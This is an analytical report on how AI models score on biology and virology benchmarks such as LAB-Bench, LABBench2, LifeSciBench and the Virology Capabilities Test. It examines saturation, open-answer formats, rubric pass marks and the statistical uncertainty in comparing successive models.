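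Akhtar and colleagues think older benchmarks saturate because published questions get into training data and developers keep adjusting their models to do well on the same fixed test. Their data are consistent with this but can't establish the cause. Older tests may instead have been easier, though that doesn't fit every case. When the mathematics questions behind MATH-500 came out in 2021, the best model in the original paper scored 6.9%. In Akhtar and colleagues' study, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500.

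The finding that larger tests are less saturated follows partly from the index's formula. With scores of 91% and 89%, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 items, 0.80 for one of 10,000 and 0.49 for one of 100,000. A correlation between size and the index would therefore appear even if large and small tests had the same gaps between models. So the finding is weak evidence that large tests keep models' scores further apart. The advice to write more items is still sound, since a larger test can detect smaller differences.

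### Private tests, open answers and expert authors

Many test-makers keep their questions private so that models can't memorise them. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear sign that this delays saturation, but they compared only 4 private benchmarks with 56 public ones. (Another copy of the paper counts 8 and 52.) If keeping questions private halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the private group would then look no better than the public one. The study therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit. Biology test-makers may want to keep some questions private anyway, because publishing them would be hazardous.

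The comparison of answer formats is based on more data. The 28 benchmarks with a fixed set of answers and the 31 with open-ended answers were of similar age, and their saturation did not differ meaningfully. A model can pick up many points from answer options alone, but the index compares only the best five models, which usually answer enough questions correctly without guessing that guessing adds little to their scores. Removing the options can make a score more trustworthy without delaying saturation.

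Expert authorship is the only design choice that seems to help. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and the paper names ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as examples that held up despite long use. The abstract presents this benefit as a finding, while the body says only that expert authorship "may improve robustness". That caution seems right, because the crowdsourced benchmarks, written by large groups of paid or volunteer contributors, were older on average, so age could explain some of the difference. The ARC-AGI example has also weakened, at least for the first version, on which *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a score of 97.5%.

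Age confounds several other comparisons, meaning that it could explain a difference that appears to come from something else:

- English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were 48.9 months old on average, against 32.9 months for the multilingual ones.
- Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answer keys or leaked questions, were more often saturated than those without. They averaged 51.5 months against 30.9, and an older test has also had more time for someone to find its faults.
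- Benchmarks made entirely by AI models or other programs had low saturation, but there were only five and all were fairly new.
- Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for age.

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing a benchmark's questions regularly, but the evidence for this is thin. Their main example of a refreshed test that resists saturation, Dynabench, is not among the sixty benchmarks. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which add new questions, have saturation indices of 0.99 and 0.77. New questions can stop models from relying on memorised answers, but if they are no harder than the old ones, the leading models may do equally well on them.

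### When saturation means mastery

Saturation can also be a good sign. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is a valid test of a skill and every leading model scores near the ceiling, the models may have mastered that skill. If ten models all correctly calculate how much water to add to a salt solution to halve its concentration, there is no hidden difference to find, and a harder test of the same calculation would be of little use.

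Whether a high score reflects mastery depends on what the questions cover and whether their answer keys are right, and the index measures neither. For example, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified plateaued partly because some of its automatic checks rejected working programs. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation especially harmful when a benchmark has known faults like these, because it can create false confidence that a question about the models' abilities has been settled. They add that lists of benchmarks written into regulation are particularly vulnerable, since regulators often can't update them as fast as the tests become outdated.

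## LAB-Bench and the tests that replaced its answer options

LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark), released by FutureHouse in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday work in a biology laboratory. By late 2025, models had matched or passed human scores on parts of it, and test-makers had begun to write versions without answer options. Models scored much lower on these versions. Lower scores leave more room for improvement, but they do not by themselves mean that a test is better at distinguishing between models.

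### Laboratory work as multiple choice

Most earlier science benchmarks tested textbook knowledge, while LAB-Bench tests several research tasks, each in a separate part. In LitQA2, a model has to find a particular paper and answer a question about it. In SuppQA, the answer is in a paper's supplementary files. FigQA and TableQA require the model to interpret an image of a figure or table. DbQA requires facts from biological databases, and SeqQA covers routine operations on DNA and protein sequences. CloningScenarios covers experiments that copy a stretch of DNA into a carrier molecule, and in ProtocolQA the model has to correct a faulty protocol.

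Laurent and colleagues, who later built LABBench2 as the successor to LAB-Bench, admit that the original benchmark was simplified in several ways to suit the models of its day. Its questions came with answer options, which kept grading simple. The prompt included any DNA sequence the model needed, and a question about a figure included the figure, so the model never had to find it.

Like the protocol items in LABBench2, a ProtocolQA item contains a planted error, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. A harmless version could use the school experiment that extracts DNA from strawberries. Pupils mash the fruit with washing-up liquid and salt, filter the mixture and pour ice-cold alcohol on top, and the DNA appears as white strands. The item writer changes "alcohol" to "water" and adds that no strands appeared. The options might be:

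A. Mash the fruit for longer.

B. Pour in ice-cold alcohol instead of water.

C. Use less salt.

D. Filter the mixture twice.

With answer options, a model can check each one against the protocol and find the right answer, even if it would never have identified the water as the problem unprompted. Without them, it has to find the wrong step among several that look ordinary. It could also give a sensible answer that doesn't match the key, such as adding more washing-up liquid, which a teacher might well try first.

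### Where scores reached human level

By 2026, Laurent and colleagues had cited several parts of LAB-Bench where AI systems were near saturation or outperformed humans. The clearest example is CloningScenarios, where scores rose steadily and passed the human level by November 2025. Laurent and colleagues warn that the human scores on this part need careful interpretation.

Scores on DbQA improved the least. Few models could search the internet when it came out, and it was still difficult for the models that Laurent and colleagues tested.

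ProtocolQA was very difficult at first, but second-hand reports from 2025 put OpenAI's model o3 at about 78% on it, compared with about 79% for experts. OpenAI had by then switched to its own version of the test, and its *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) gives no multiple-choice score for ProtocolQA, so OpenAI has not confirmed either figure.

### ProtocolQA without the options

OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42%. OpenAI also reports a "consensus" baseline of 54%, presumably the score the group would get by pooling its answers.

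In April 2025, every version of o3 and the smaller o4-mini that OpenAI tested scored below 54%, and all but one scored below 42%. The exception was a version of o3 that could browse the internet and that OpenAI had trained to comply with even unsafe requests. Browsing makes a score harder to interpret because a model may look up an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI adds that even without browsing, a model might have learned something from online discussions of the original questions.

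Ten months later, the results had hardly changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that all the models compared scored below both expert baselines. OpenAI ran the newest, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, without browsing. The models declined fewer than 4% of the questions, so refusals cannot explain much of the shortfall.

A score of 43.8% has circulated for GPT-5.3-Codex, which would put it slightly above the median expert's 42% and contradict OpenAI's own statement. But on 108 questions, a score near 43% has a standard error of 4.8 points, so such a model could easily score above or below 42% by chance. Two models that score around 40% would need to be about 13 points apart for their totals alone to show a significant difference.

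The questions became harder for everyone when the answer options were removed. Experts' scores fell from about 79% to 42% (the median) or 54% (the consensus), so the models' scores in the two formats, 78% and the low forties, should not be read as a single series showing a decline. The published figures do not provide a way to convert one scale into the other. If the old 79% corresponds to the median, o3 may have been just behind the experts in both formats, and removing the options changed its relative position very little. If it corresponds to the consensus, o3 without browsing went from level with the experts to more than ten points behind. Both comparisons are rough because the expert groups were also different.

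The formats also measure different skills. In multiple choice, a model has to recognise the right repair, with some help from clues that answer options tend to contain, while in the open-answer format it has to find the repair unaided and state it in a way that the grader accepts. A chart of progress should therefore start a new line where the format changes.

OpenAI's open version does leave more room for improvement. A model that matched the experts would have about 21 points left to gain on the multiple-choice version and 46 or 58 on the open one, depending on the baseline. Some of those points may be unattainable, because the experts' low scores could mean that several questions have more than one reasonable answer, which would put the highest achievable score well below 100%.

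The same doubt applies to TroubleshootingBench, a newer OpenAI test. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, changed any that came from a publication, and made three questions about each. Twelve experts took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was only 36.4%. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as two versions of GPT-5.2. So an open-answer test with unpublished material can also fail to separate successive models, even when experts score low.

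### LABBench2

LABBench2 has 1,912 tasks and covers most of the same skills as LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues removed the answer options and put each task in a more realistic setting.

| Skill | LAB-Bench | LABBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading figures and tables | The model sees a picture and picks an option | The model writes an answer from the picture, from the whole paper, or after finding the paper itself |
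| Using databases | Questions about specific entries | Questions about more obscure entries, from 43 sources |
| Handling DNA and protein sequences | The sequence is in the prompt | The sequence is in the prompt or a file, or the model has to retrieve it |
| Repairing protocols | The model picks a repair | The protocols are longer and the model has to name the one important error |
| Planning cloning | A question about one aspect of an experiment | A complete plan, which a program checks by simulation |

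New tasks also cover patents, clinical trials and the quality of evidence. For evidence quality, the model is given a research question and has to identify why a panel of experts excluded a particular study from their review of that question.

Laurent and colleagues gave both benchmarks to the same models. Accuracy was lower on the newer one for every model and every kind of task they compared, by 26% to 46% (presumably percentage points). They attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic tasks, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Most of the questions are also new, and only the literature part reuses some old ones, reworded.

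The figure and table tasks offer a cleaner comparison because each figure or table appears in all three settings. Models did best when given only the image of the figure or table, worse when they had to locate it in the full paper, and worst when they had to find the paper first. The questions had open answers in all three settings, so these drops come from having to search. Removing the answer options is evidently only part of what makes LABBench2 hard.

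A harder test can separate models better even if it has no more items. In log-odds, 90% and 95% are about as far apart as 50% and 68%, but on a 100-item test the first gap is only about 1.3 standard errors and the second is about 2.6. A harder test of the same skill could therefore distinguish two models that an easy one could not. The gain disappears if the added difficulty affects both models but is unrelated to that skill. For example, if neither model can open a certain type of file, both will fail every task that requires opening one.

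Tools can also narrow the gaps between models' scores. When Laurent and colleagues let the models run code, scores on the sequence and cloning tasks rose substantially and the differences between models shrank. They call tool use a "great equalizer" on these tasks. A program can count the letters in a DNA sequence perfectly whichever model runs it, so the score depends less on the model's own ability. Tools make the models more capable, but the benchmark becomes less useful for comparing them.

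A single total can also hide large differences among the sequence tasks. Models did well at judging a sequence as a whole, such as how repetitive it is, and badly at finding or changing a short stretch within a long one. The testing set-up lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score on tasks with files, because its interface did not accept some of the file types used.

The published LABBench2 scores are for models such as Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are a poor guide to how much room for improvement remains. LABBench2 has only 14 cloning tasks, and *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) separately tests cloning design and protocol development.

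### LifeSciBench and its marking scheme

The most ambitious of the open-answer tests, *LifeSciBench*, has 750 tasks whose answers have no single correct wording. Liu, Ho and colleagues (2026) explain that each task resembles a request a scientist might make to a knowledgeable colleague. About half come with files such as figures, tables or sequence data. OpenAI developed the benchmark with Tacit Labs, and 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote the tasks.

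Each task has a rubric, a list of marking criteria worth different numbers of points. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria in all, about 25 per task. A response's score is the share of the available points it earns, and a response passes if it scores at least 70%. Each model therefore gets a mean score across tasks and a pass rate.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model receives measurements from a slice of tumour tissue and has to identify the kinds of cell present and recommend targeted treatments. The criteria total 76 points, with 30 for sorting the tissue, 21 for the possible drug targets and 25 for the recommendation. A response that earned every point except those for the recommendation would score 51, or 67%, and fail, but three more points would be enough to pass.

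The researchers tested five models in June 2026. The best was GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model specialised for the life sciences. It earned an average of 57.6% of the available points per task and passed 36.1% of the tasks.

| Model | Mean score | Pass rate | Pass rate estimated from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% | 25% |
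| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% | 21% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% | 13% |

### How a pass mark changes the range

A pass mark can make the difference between two models look larger or smaller than it is. If one model scored 65% on every task and another scored 72%, their pass rates would be 0% and 100%. If they scored 20% and 60%, both pass rates would be 0% despite the larger difference. Similarly, a model that scored 75% on every task would have the same pass rate as one that scored 100% on every task.

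Real scores vary from task to task, which softens the effect. Suppose that a model's task scores form a bell curve around its mean, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The expected pass rate is the part of the curve above 70%:

P = 1 − Φ( (70 − m) / 27 )

Here m is the mean score in percent, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The last column of the table uses this formula. The 27 points are fitted to the published results. Real scores cannot follow a bell curve exactly because they stop at 0% and 100%, but the estimates are within about a point of the reported pass rates for four of the five models. GPT-Rosalind's pass rate is about four points above its estimate, so its scores are probably less even, with more responses above the mark.

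By the same formula, raising the mean score from 20% to 30% adds about 4 points to the pass rate, raising it from 40% to 50% adds about 10, and raising it from 60% to 70% adds about 14. If future models' mean scores rise steadily, their pass rates will therefore seem to accelerate as the mean approaches 70%. Once most responses are above the pass mark, the pass rate will level off even if responses keep getting more complete.

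From GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind, the mean score rises by 5.7 points and the pass rate by 10.4. The larger rise adds little evidence of improvement, because the standard error of the difference also grows, from roughly 1.4 points to 2.4 if task scores vary as the formula assumes. The improvement is a little over four standard errors on both measures, so a reader who saw only the pass rates might overestimate the newer model's lead.

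Both numbers are still worth reporting because a scientist who plans to check and complete a model's work may care about partial credit, while one who wants to use the result directly needs something closer to a pass. GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on 109 tasks that it passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues think it often found relevant evidence on such tasks but missed a requirement or left a calculation unfinished.

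### Tasks that no model passed

None of the five models produced a passing response on 171 tasks, or 22.8% of LifeSciBench. Another 93 tasks had passing responses from only one model. At the easy end, at least three models passed each of 148 tasks at least half the time. In June 2026, the benchmark therefore still had many tasks on which a better model could score higher.

How many of the 171 are solvable is less certain. Some may be beyond the models, and others may have rubrics that a good answer cannot satisfy. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the second problem by requiring either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among specialists. If one in five of the unpassed tasks were faulty anyway, the highest possible pass rate would be about 95%. (A pass mark gives some protection here, because an otherwise perfect response can lose up to 30% of the points to bad criteria and still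 pass.)

The total also hides where GPT-Rosalind improved on GPT-5.5. Its pass rate was 15.2 points higher on text-only tasks, at 45.1%, but only 6.2 points higher on tasks with files or web links, at 28.1%. Liu and colleagues found almost no gain on criteria that required the model to generate or build something, such as a DNA construct. The overall rise would therefore mislead an evaluator who wanted to know whether the newer model was better at producing exact designs.

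By contrast, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have mean scores only 0.4 points apart but different strengths. Gemini had the highest score on 214 tasks and GPT-Rosalind on 386, so GPT-5.5 and the other two models could have led alone on at most 150 between them. Some of Gemini's leads must be luck, and GPT-5.5 may have had fewer chances to lead if GPT-Rosalind, from the same company, is strong on the same tasks. But Liu and colleagues report that Gemini's leads were more common on some difficult tasks with exact outputs, which suggests that part of the difference is real.

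Small categories need more caution. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that the pass rate for scientific communication rose from 56.3% for GPT-5.5 to 71.1% for GPT-Rosalind. That category has nine tasks, and the standard error of each score is around 15 points, so a rise of this size could easily be due to chance.

### GeneBench-Pro

Some multi-step work can be graded without a rubric. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools, on analyses of genetic and other biological data. The agent has to clean the data, choose a statistical model and draw a conclusion. Liu and colleagues explain that the data are artificial, which lets the test-makers ensure that only one route leads to the correct numerical result, and a grader can then check that number.

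GeneBench came out on 23 April 2026. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes a harder and broader version that the same researchers released just under ten weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, agents have to decide, for example, whether a pattern reflects biology or noise. Replacing a benchmark this soon makes long-term comparisons difficult, because each version has its own scale and evaluators must rerun older models to measure how much has changed. The early replacement does not necessarily mean that models had saturated the first version.

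### What open answers cost

Grading becomes a source of error when a program can no longer mark answers by matching letters. The effect is largest near a pass mark. For example, a rubric might have 25 equally weighted criteria, of which a response must meet 18 to pass. If a grader misjudges one criterion in 20 at random, a response that truly meets 18 would fail about 48% of the time, and one that meets 17 would pass about 16% of the time. The mean score would fall by only about two percentage points. These errors do little harm if they affect all models equally, but a grader could also prefer one model's writing style.

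Liu and colleagues checked their automated grader against independent experts, who marked a sample of responses with the same rubrics. OpenAI warns that tasks with exact answers may look harder partly because the marking is stricter. GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of the numerical tasks, where a small error in calculation or formatting can cause a response to fail.

Each run also takes more work. Scoring one model once on LifeSciBench takes 19,020 judgements, while WMDP-Bio takes 1,273 comparisons of letters. If a language model does the marking, every judgement uses computing time, and repeating the whole test to reduce noise multiplies that time. Writing the tasks is also labor-intensive. LifeSciBench needed 453 independent reviewers in addition to the 173 authors, and each accepted task went through at least two rounds of expert review.

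That expense probably explains why many open-answer tests are small. LifeSciBench is large for its kind, but the open version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions and TroubleshootingBench has 156, in groups of three that share a protocol. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a still newer test, Bio-Probe, which appears in OpenAI's system card for that model. In Bio-Probe, a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and the test uses just 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Models cannot have memorised these results, but with so few of them an evaluator could detect only a very large improvement.

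OpenAI developed LifeSciBench, and three of the five models in the comparison are its own, including the winner. Liu and colleagues disclose this and ask readers to take it into account. Even without cheating, a company's researchers may introduce bias by choosing tasks that resemble what they already train models to do, or by adjusting a rubric after seeing how their own model answers. The task categories are based on a survey of practising scientists, which reduces this risk somewhat, and Gemini's 214 leads suggest that the tasks don't uniformly favour OpenAI's models.

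Outside evaluators could settle this by running the test themselves, but OpenAI says licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit what it releases. Laurent and colleagues published the LABBench2 tasks and the program that runs them, so anyone can check their results, although the tasks may end up in the training data of future models.

### How quickly the tests have filled up

The dates below show when researchers last reported how much room each test had left for higher scores. BixBench, a 2025 test of biological data analysis, is a useful comparison because it also requires many steps and code.

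| Test | Released | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| CloningScenarios, multiple choice | 2024 | Above human level by November 2025 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 2024 | About level with experts in 2025, on second-hand figures |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | By December 2024 | Below the median expert in February 2026, without browsing |
| BixBench | 2025 | Mostly saturated by June 2026 |
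| LABBench2 | 2026 | Well below LAB-Bench scores at release |
| LifeSciBench | June 2026 | Best pass rate 36.1% at release |

The open version of ProtocolQA has lasted longer than the multiple-choice one, at least when models cannot browse. That could be because diagnosing a fault is harder than recognising the repair, or because ambiguous questions hold the scores down. Not every realistic test can be expected to last as long. Liu and colleagues already described BixBench as mostly saturated in mid-2026, no more than a year and a half after its release. This fits the finding by Akhtar and colleagues that benchmarks with open-ended answers are about as saturated as those with fixed ones. LABBench2 and LifeSciBench had much more room for improvement at release than LAB-Bench has now, but their release scores cannot show how long that room will last.

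## The Virology Capabilities Test: a hard test that has stopped spreading models out

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have failed or given puzzling results. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, released it in 2025. It was much harder than the multiple-choice tests AI companies were using at the time. When Ho and Berg examined the three most common public benchmarks that June, VCT was the only one that models had not largely saturated. The best score has since risen from about 44% to about 61%. But each new leading model now scores only a few points above the last, and on 322 questions a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

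### How virologists wrote the questions

Virologists learn much of their craft from colleagues and from their own failed experiments, and little of this gets into textbooks. To test that practical knowledge, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, some of them at a conference, according to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. They had nearly six years of experience on average. In total, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work.

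Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and neither the writers nor the reviewers knew who the others were. People without virology training also tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped any question they could answer. Fewer than two-thirds of the questions were kept. The final 322 include 221 with an image, such as a photograph of cells, and 101 with text only.

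The search filter makes it unlikely that a model can look up the answers. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the filter may also have raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys, though the expert reviewers should have caught most of these.

VCT covers standard methods that virologists use every day. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, and also a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

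### All-or-nothing marking

Most published VCT scores come from a format in which a list of statements follows each question. The test-taker has to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. An invented question in this style might be:

A class mixes baker's yeast with sugar water in bottles and stretches a balloon over each neck. One group's balloon stays flat. Which of these could explain it?

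A. The water was boiling when the group added the yeast.

B. The balloon had a small hole.

C. The yeast was many years out of date.

D. The group used brown sugar instead of white.

E. The bottle was made of green glass.

The answer is A, B and C. A pupil who selects A and C but misses B scores nothing.

This rule makes guessing nearly useless. Someone who tosses a coin for each of k statements matches the whole key with probability (1/2)^k, which is 1 in 32, or about 3%, for five statements. Questions in the current version of VCT have four to ten statements, so the chance score for a single question is between 0.1% and 6%, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option test. Even a guesser who knew that exactly three statements were correct on a five-statement question would be right only one time in ten.

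The marking also changes how scores rise with knowledge. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a whole question with k statements right is p^k.

| Share of statements judged correctly | Score with 4 statements | With 5 statements | With 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 32% | 24% | 6% |
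| 90% | 66% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% | 60% |

Independence is a crude assumption, because someone who understands an experiment will tend to get all its statements right. Still, the table shows that improving from 90% to 95% on single statements adds 18 points to the score on five-statement questions. The format therefore separates strong models that would look almost equal if each statement were scored on its own.

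### What the experts scored

To get an expert baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas they said they knew best. The virologists could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. A later SecureBio chart shows the expert baseline at 21.6%. The difference is too small to matter here and could reflect the use of a median instead of an average.

Specialists scored only 22% on questions in their own field, but all-or-nothing marking exaggerates how much they struggled. On five-statement questions, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would score about 22%. By the same arithmetic, a model that scores 61% judges about 91% of statements correctly.

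SecureBio also compared the models with each expert on the questions that expert had answered. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test came out, scored 43.8% on the full set and beat 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81%. About three dozen experts took part, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. If there were 36, o3 beat 34 of them and Gemini beat 29.

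SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro already had. Both models were at the 100th percentile, so no later model can rank higher, although GPT-5.5 still got almost half of the questions wrong and scores on the test itself can still rise.

A team of virologists would be a tougher comparison. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $37,000 grant for a study of how experts score on VCT when they work together.

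### Scores from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's own results for OpenAI's models on the full set show a steady rise. The last column is calculated as if each pair of scores came from separate samples of 322 questions.

| Model | Score on all 322 questions | Rise since the model above | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 8.2 points | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 2 | 0.5 |
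| GPT-6 Astra | about 58% | 4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | 3 | 0.8 |

The last two scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which puts the newer model roughly three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software that helps a model carry out longer tasks.

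None of the last three steps is distinguishable from chance on its own. Together they total nine points, or 2.3 standard errors, so VCT can still show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-5.5, but it has trouble separating neighbouring models. In SecureBio's chart, Claude Opus 5.5 is level with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top.

Although the scores are bunched together, they may not have reached a plateau. SecureBio's results for OpenAI's models rose by eight points in the year to April 2026 and by nine in the next seven months, with no sign of slowing. The case for a plateau depends on the Hindustan Times article from May 2026, which put the latest models at 55% to 61%. If those scores are comparable with SecureBio's, the best result did not change between May and December.

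These scores may well not be comparable. In April, SecureBio described GPT-5.5's 52.0% as the highest score it had recorded on the full set. The higher range could come from the text-only questions, a different test set-up or models that SecureBio had not yet assessed.

### The text-only questions

Many evaluators use only the questions without images, because some models cannot read pictures. These scores should be tracked separately from scores on the full test, because the text-only questions may be easier or harder than the rest. There are also only about a hundred of them, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, compared with 2.8 on the full test.

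Even this small set has separated two models that WMDP-Bio could not. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly equal scores on WMDP-Bio, at 86.4% and 86.3%. On the 101 text-only VCT questions, they scored 27.3% and 40.7%. The 13-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so Llama 4 Maverick evidently had much less of the practical knowledge that VCT tests.

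Stronger models score close together on the text-only set too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 openly available models on the 107 text-only questions of the newer version, VCT-v2. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 52%, and two Kimi models tied at 50.5%. The top five scores give a value of 0.93 on the saturation index proposed by Akhtar and colleagues, using its default settings, which is in the "very high" band. Even the best model missed more than 40% of the questions, so the clustering looks like stagnation.

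### Testing the three-point gap

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the full set amounts to about ten questions. Compared as separate samples, the two scores have these standard errors:

GPT-6.2 Astra: √(0.61 × 0.39 / 322) = 0.027, or 2.7 points

GPT-6 Astra: √(0.58 × 0.42 / 322) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

Difference: √(2.7² + 2.8²) = 3.9 points

The gap is therefore about 0.8 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of nearly five points to a rise of nearly eleven.

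A paired comparison could give a more precise answer, depending on how often the two models disagree. The counts below are invented. In both columns, the newer model gets 197 questions right and the older one 187.

| | Models that usually agree | Models that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 182 | 142 |
| Only the newer model right | 15 | 55 |
| Only the older model right | 5 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 80 |
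| Gap | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Paired standard error | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 2.3 | 1.0 |

In the first column, the newer model wins 15 of the 20 questions that only one of the two models got right, which would be fairly good evidence that it is better. In the second, it wins 55 of 100, which could easily happen by chance. The totals are the same, so we would need the models' answers to individual questions to tell which column is closer to the truth.

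### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

SecureBio runs each model on the test at least ten times and averages the scores. It reports 52.0% ± 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, which seems far too precise for a test of 322 questions. The margin presumably includes only how much the average would change if SecureBio ran the same questions again, and not the larger error from the choice of questions.

Both kinds of error appear in the formula for the standard error of an averaged score:

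SE² = V_items / n + V_runs / (nK)

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs. V_items measures how much the model's chance of success varies from one question to another, and V_runs measures how much its answers to the same question vary between runs. For questions marked right or wrong, the two add up to s(1 − s), where s is the score. This sum is about 0.25 for GPT-5.5.

If ±0.3 is the standard error over ten runs, V_runs is 322 × 10 × 0.003² = 0.029, which leaves 0.221 for V_items. A single run would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and ten runs would reduce it to 2.6. A thousand more runs would barely change it, because repetition shrinks only the V_runs term, so a much smaller error would require more questions.

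Meta names the same two sources of error and includes both in its confidence intervals. Its 95% intervals on the 101 text-only questions are ±6 to ±8 points, even though it too averages over repeated runs. Most of the difference between Meta's margins and SecureBio's comes from what the margins include, so Meta's wider margins don't imply that it tested its models carelessly.

The smaller margin is the right one if an evaluator only wants to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra does better on these particular 322 questions, because then only run-to-run variation matters. With a margin of 0.3 points on each score, a three-point gap would be about seven standard errors. But SecureBio uses the questions as a sample of practical virology, and a claim about virology must also account for the error from having only 322 of them.

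Even on the same questions, the gap between the two models also calls for caution because it is about as large as the spread among versions of one model. SecureBio tested four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards, and they scored between about 59% and 62%. SecureBio reports mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

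### Why scores might stall near 60%

If leading models do stay near 60%, the cause could be mistakes in the answer keys, questions on which experts disagree, or knowledge the models lack. The total score cannot show which, and all-or-nothing marking makes them especially hard to tell apart. A model that judges 90% of statements correctly scores 59% on five-statement questions. A perfect model would also score 59% if the keys were wrong or disputable on 10% of the statements:

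Effective ceiling = (1 − d)^k = 0.9⁵ = 0.59

where d is the share of faulty statements. With 5% faulty, the ceiling would be 77%. These figures assume that the faults are spread evenly. If they cluster in a few bad questions, the ceiling is higher.

There is little direct evidence of wrong answer keys. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If the models were right on five such questions, correcting the keys would add less than two points to their scores.

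There is more reason to suspect disagreement among experts. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and other virologists with internet access matched it 22% of the time in their own specialities. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus, and that models do better because their training text contains the views of many experts. But the low score could also mean that some questions have several defensible answers. A virologist who suggested a sensible fix that the question writers had not thought of would be marked wrong.

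The comparison with teams, if accurate, is some evidence for the same conclusion. According to the Hindustan Times article, the latest models scored about as well as teams of top virologists. Team members can correct one another's mistakes and fill gaps in one another's knowledge. If teams also score only about 60%, many of the remaining questions may have answer keys that even well-informed people would not agree with or reach on their own, but those questions could equally be very hard.

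The best argument that the models themselves limit scores is that scores keep rising. OpenAI's models have gained 17 points since o3, so at least that much of the earlier shortfall came from missing knowledge or skill, not bad answer keys. Models can probably gain some of the remaining 39 points too. Reading images may be one obstacle, which an evaluator could check by comparing a model's scores on questions with and without pictures.

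Reviewing the questions that all leading models miss would help show whether the answer key is wrong or the questions are hard. If models from different companies choose the same "wrong" statements, the key should be rechecked, whereas scattered wrong answers make it more likely that the question is hard. The review would require people whose judgement is more reliable than the original key, and SecureBio has begun to wonder how to measure progress where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

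### VCT-v2

SecureBio has also revised the test. VCT-v2, released on 24 July 2026, has 279 questions instead of 322. Questions with images fell from 221 to 172, while text-only questions rose from 101 to 107.

SecureBio describes the new version as more resistant to shortcuts, which are ways of finding the answer without understanding the experiment. In the yeast question above, for example, a test-taker could rule out the colour of the glass as an unlikely cause without knowing anything about yeast. All-or-nothing marking makes such clues less useful, but they still help because each statement a model can dismiss on sight leaves fewer to judge.

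GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts contributed little to its score on the original test. This is reassuring, given how many WMDP-Bio questions could be guessed.

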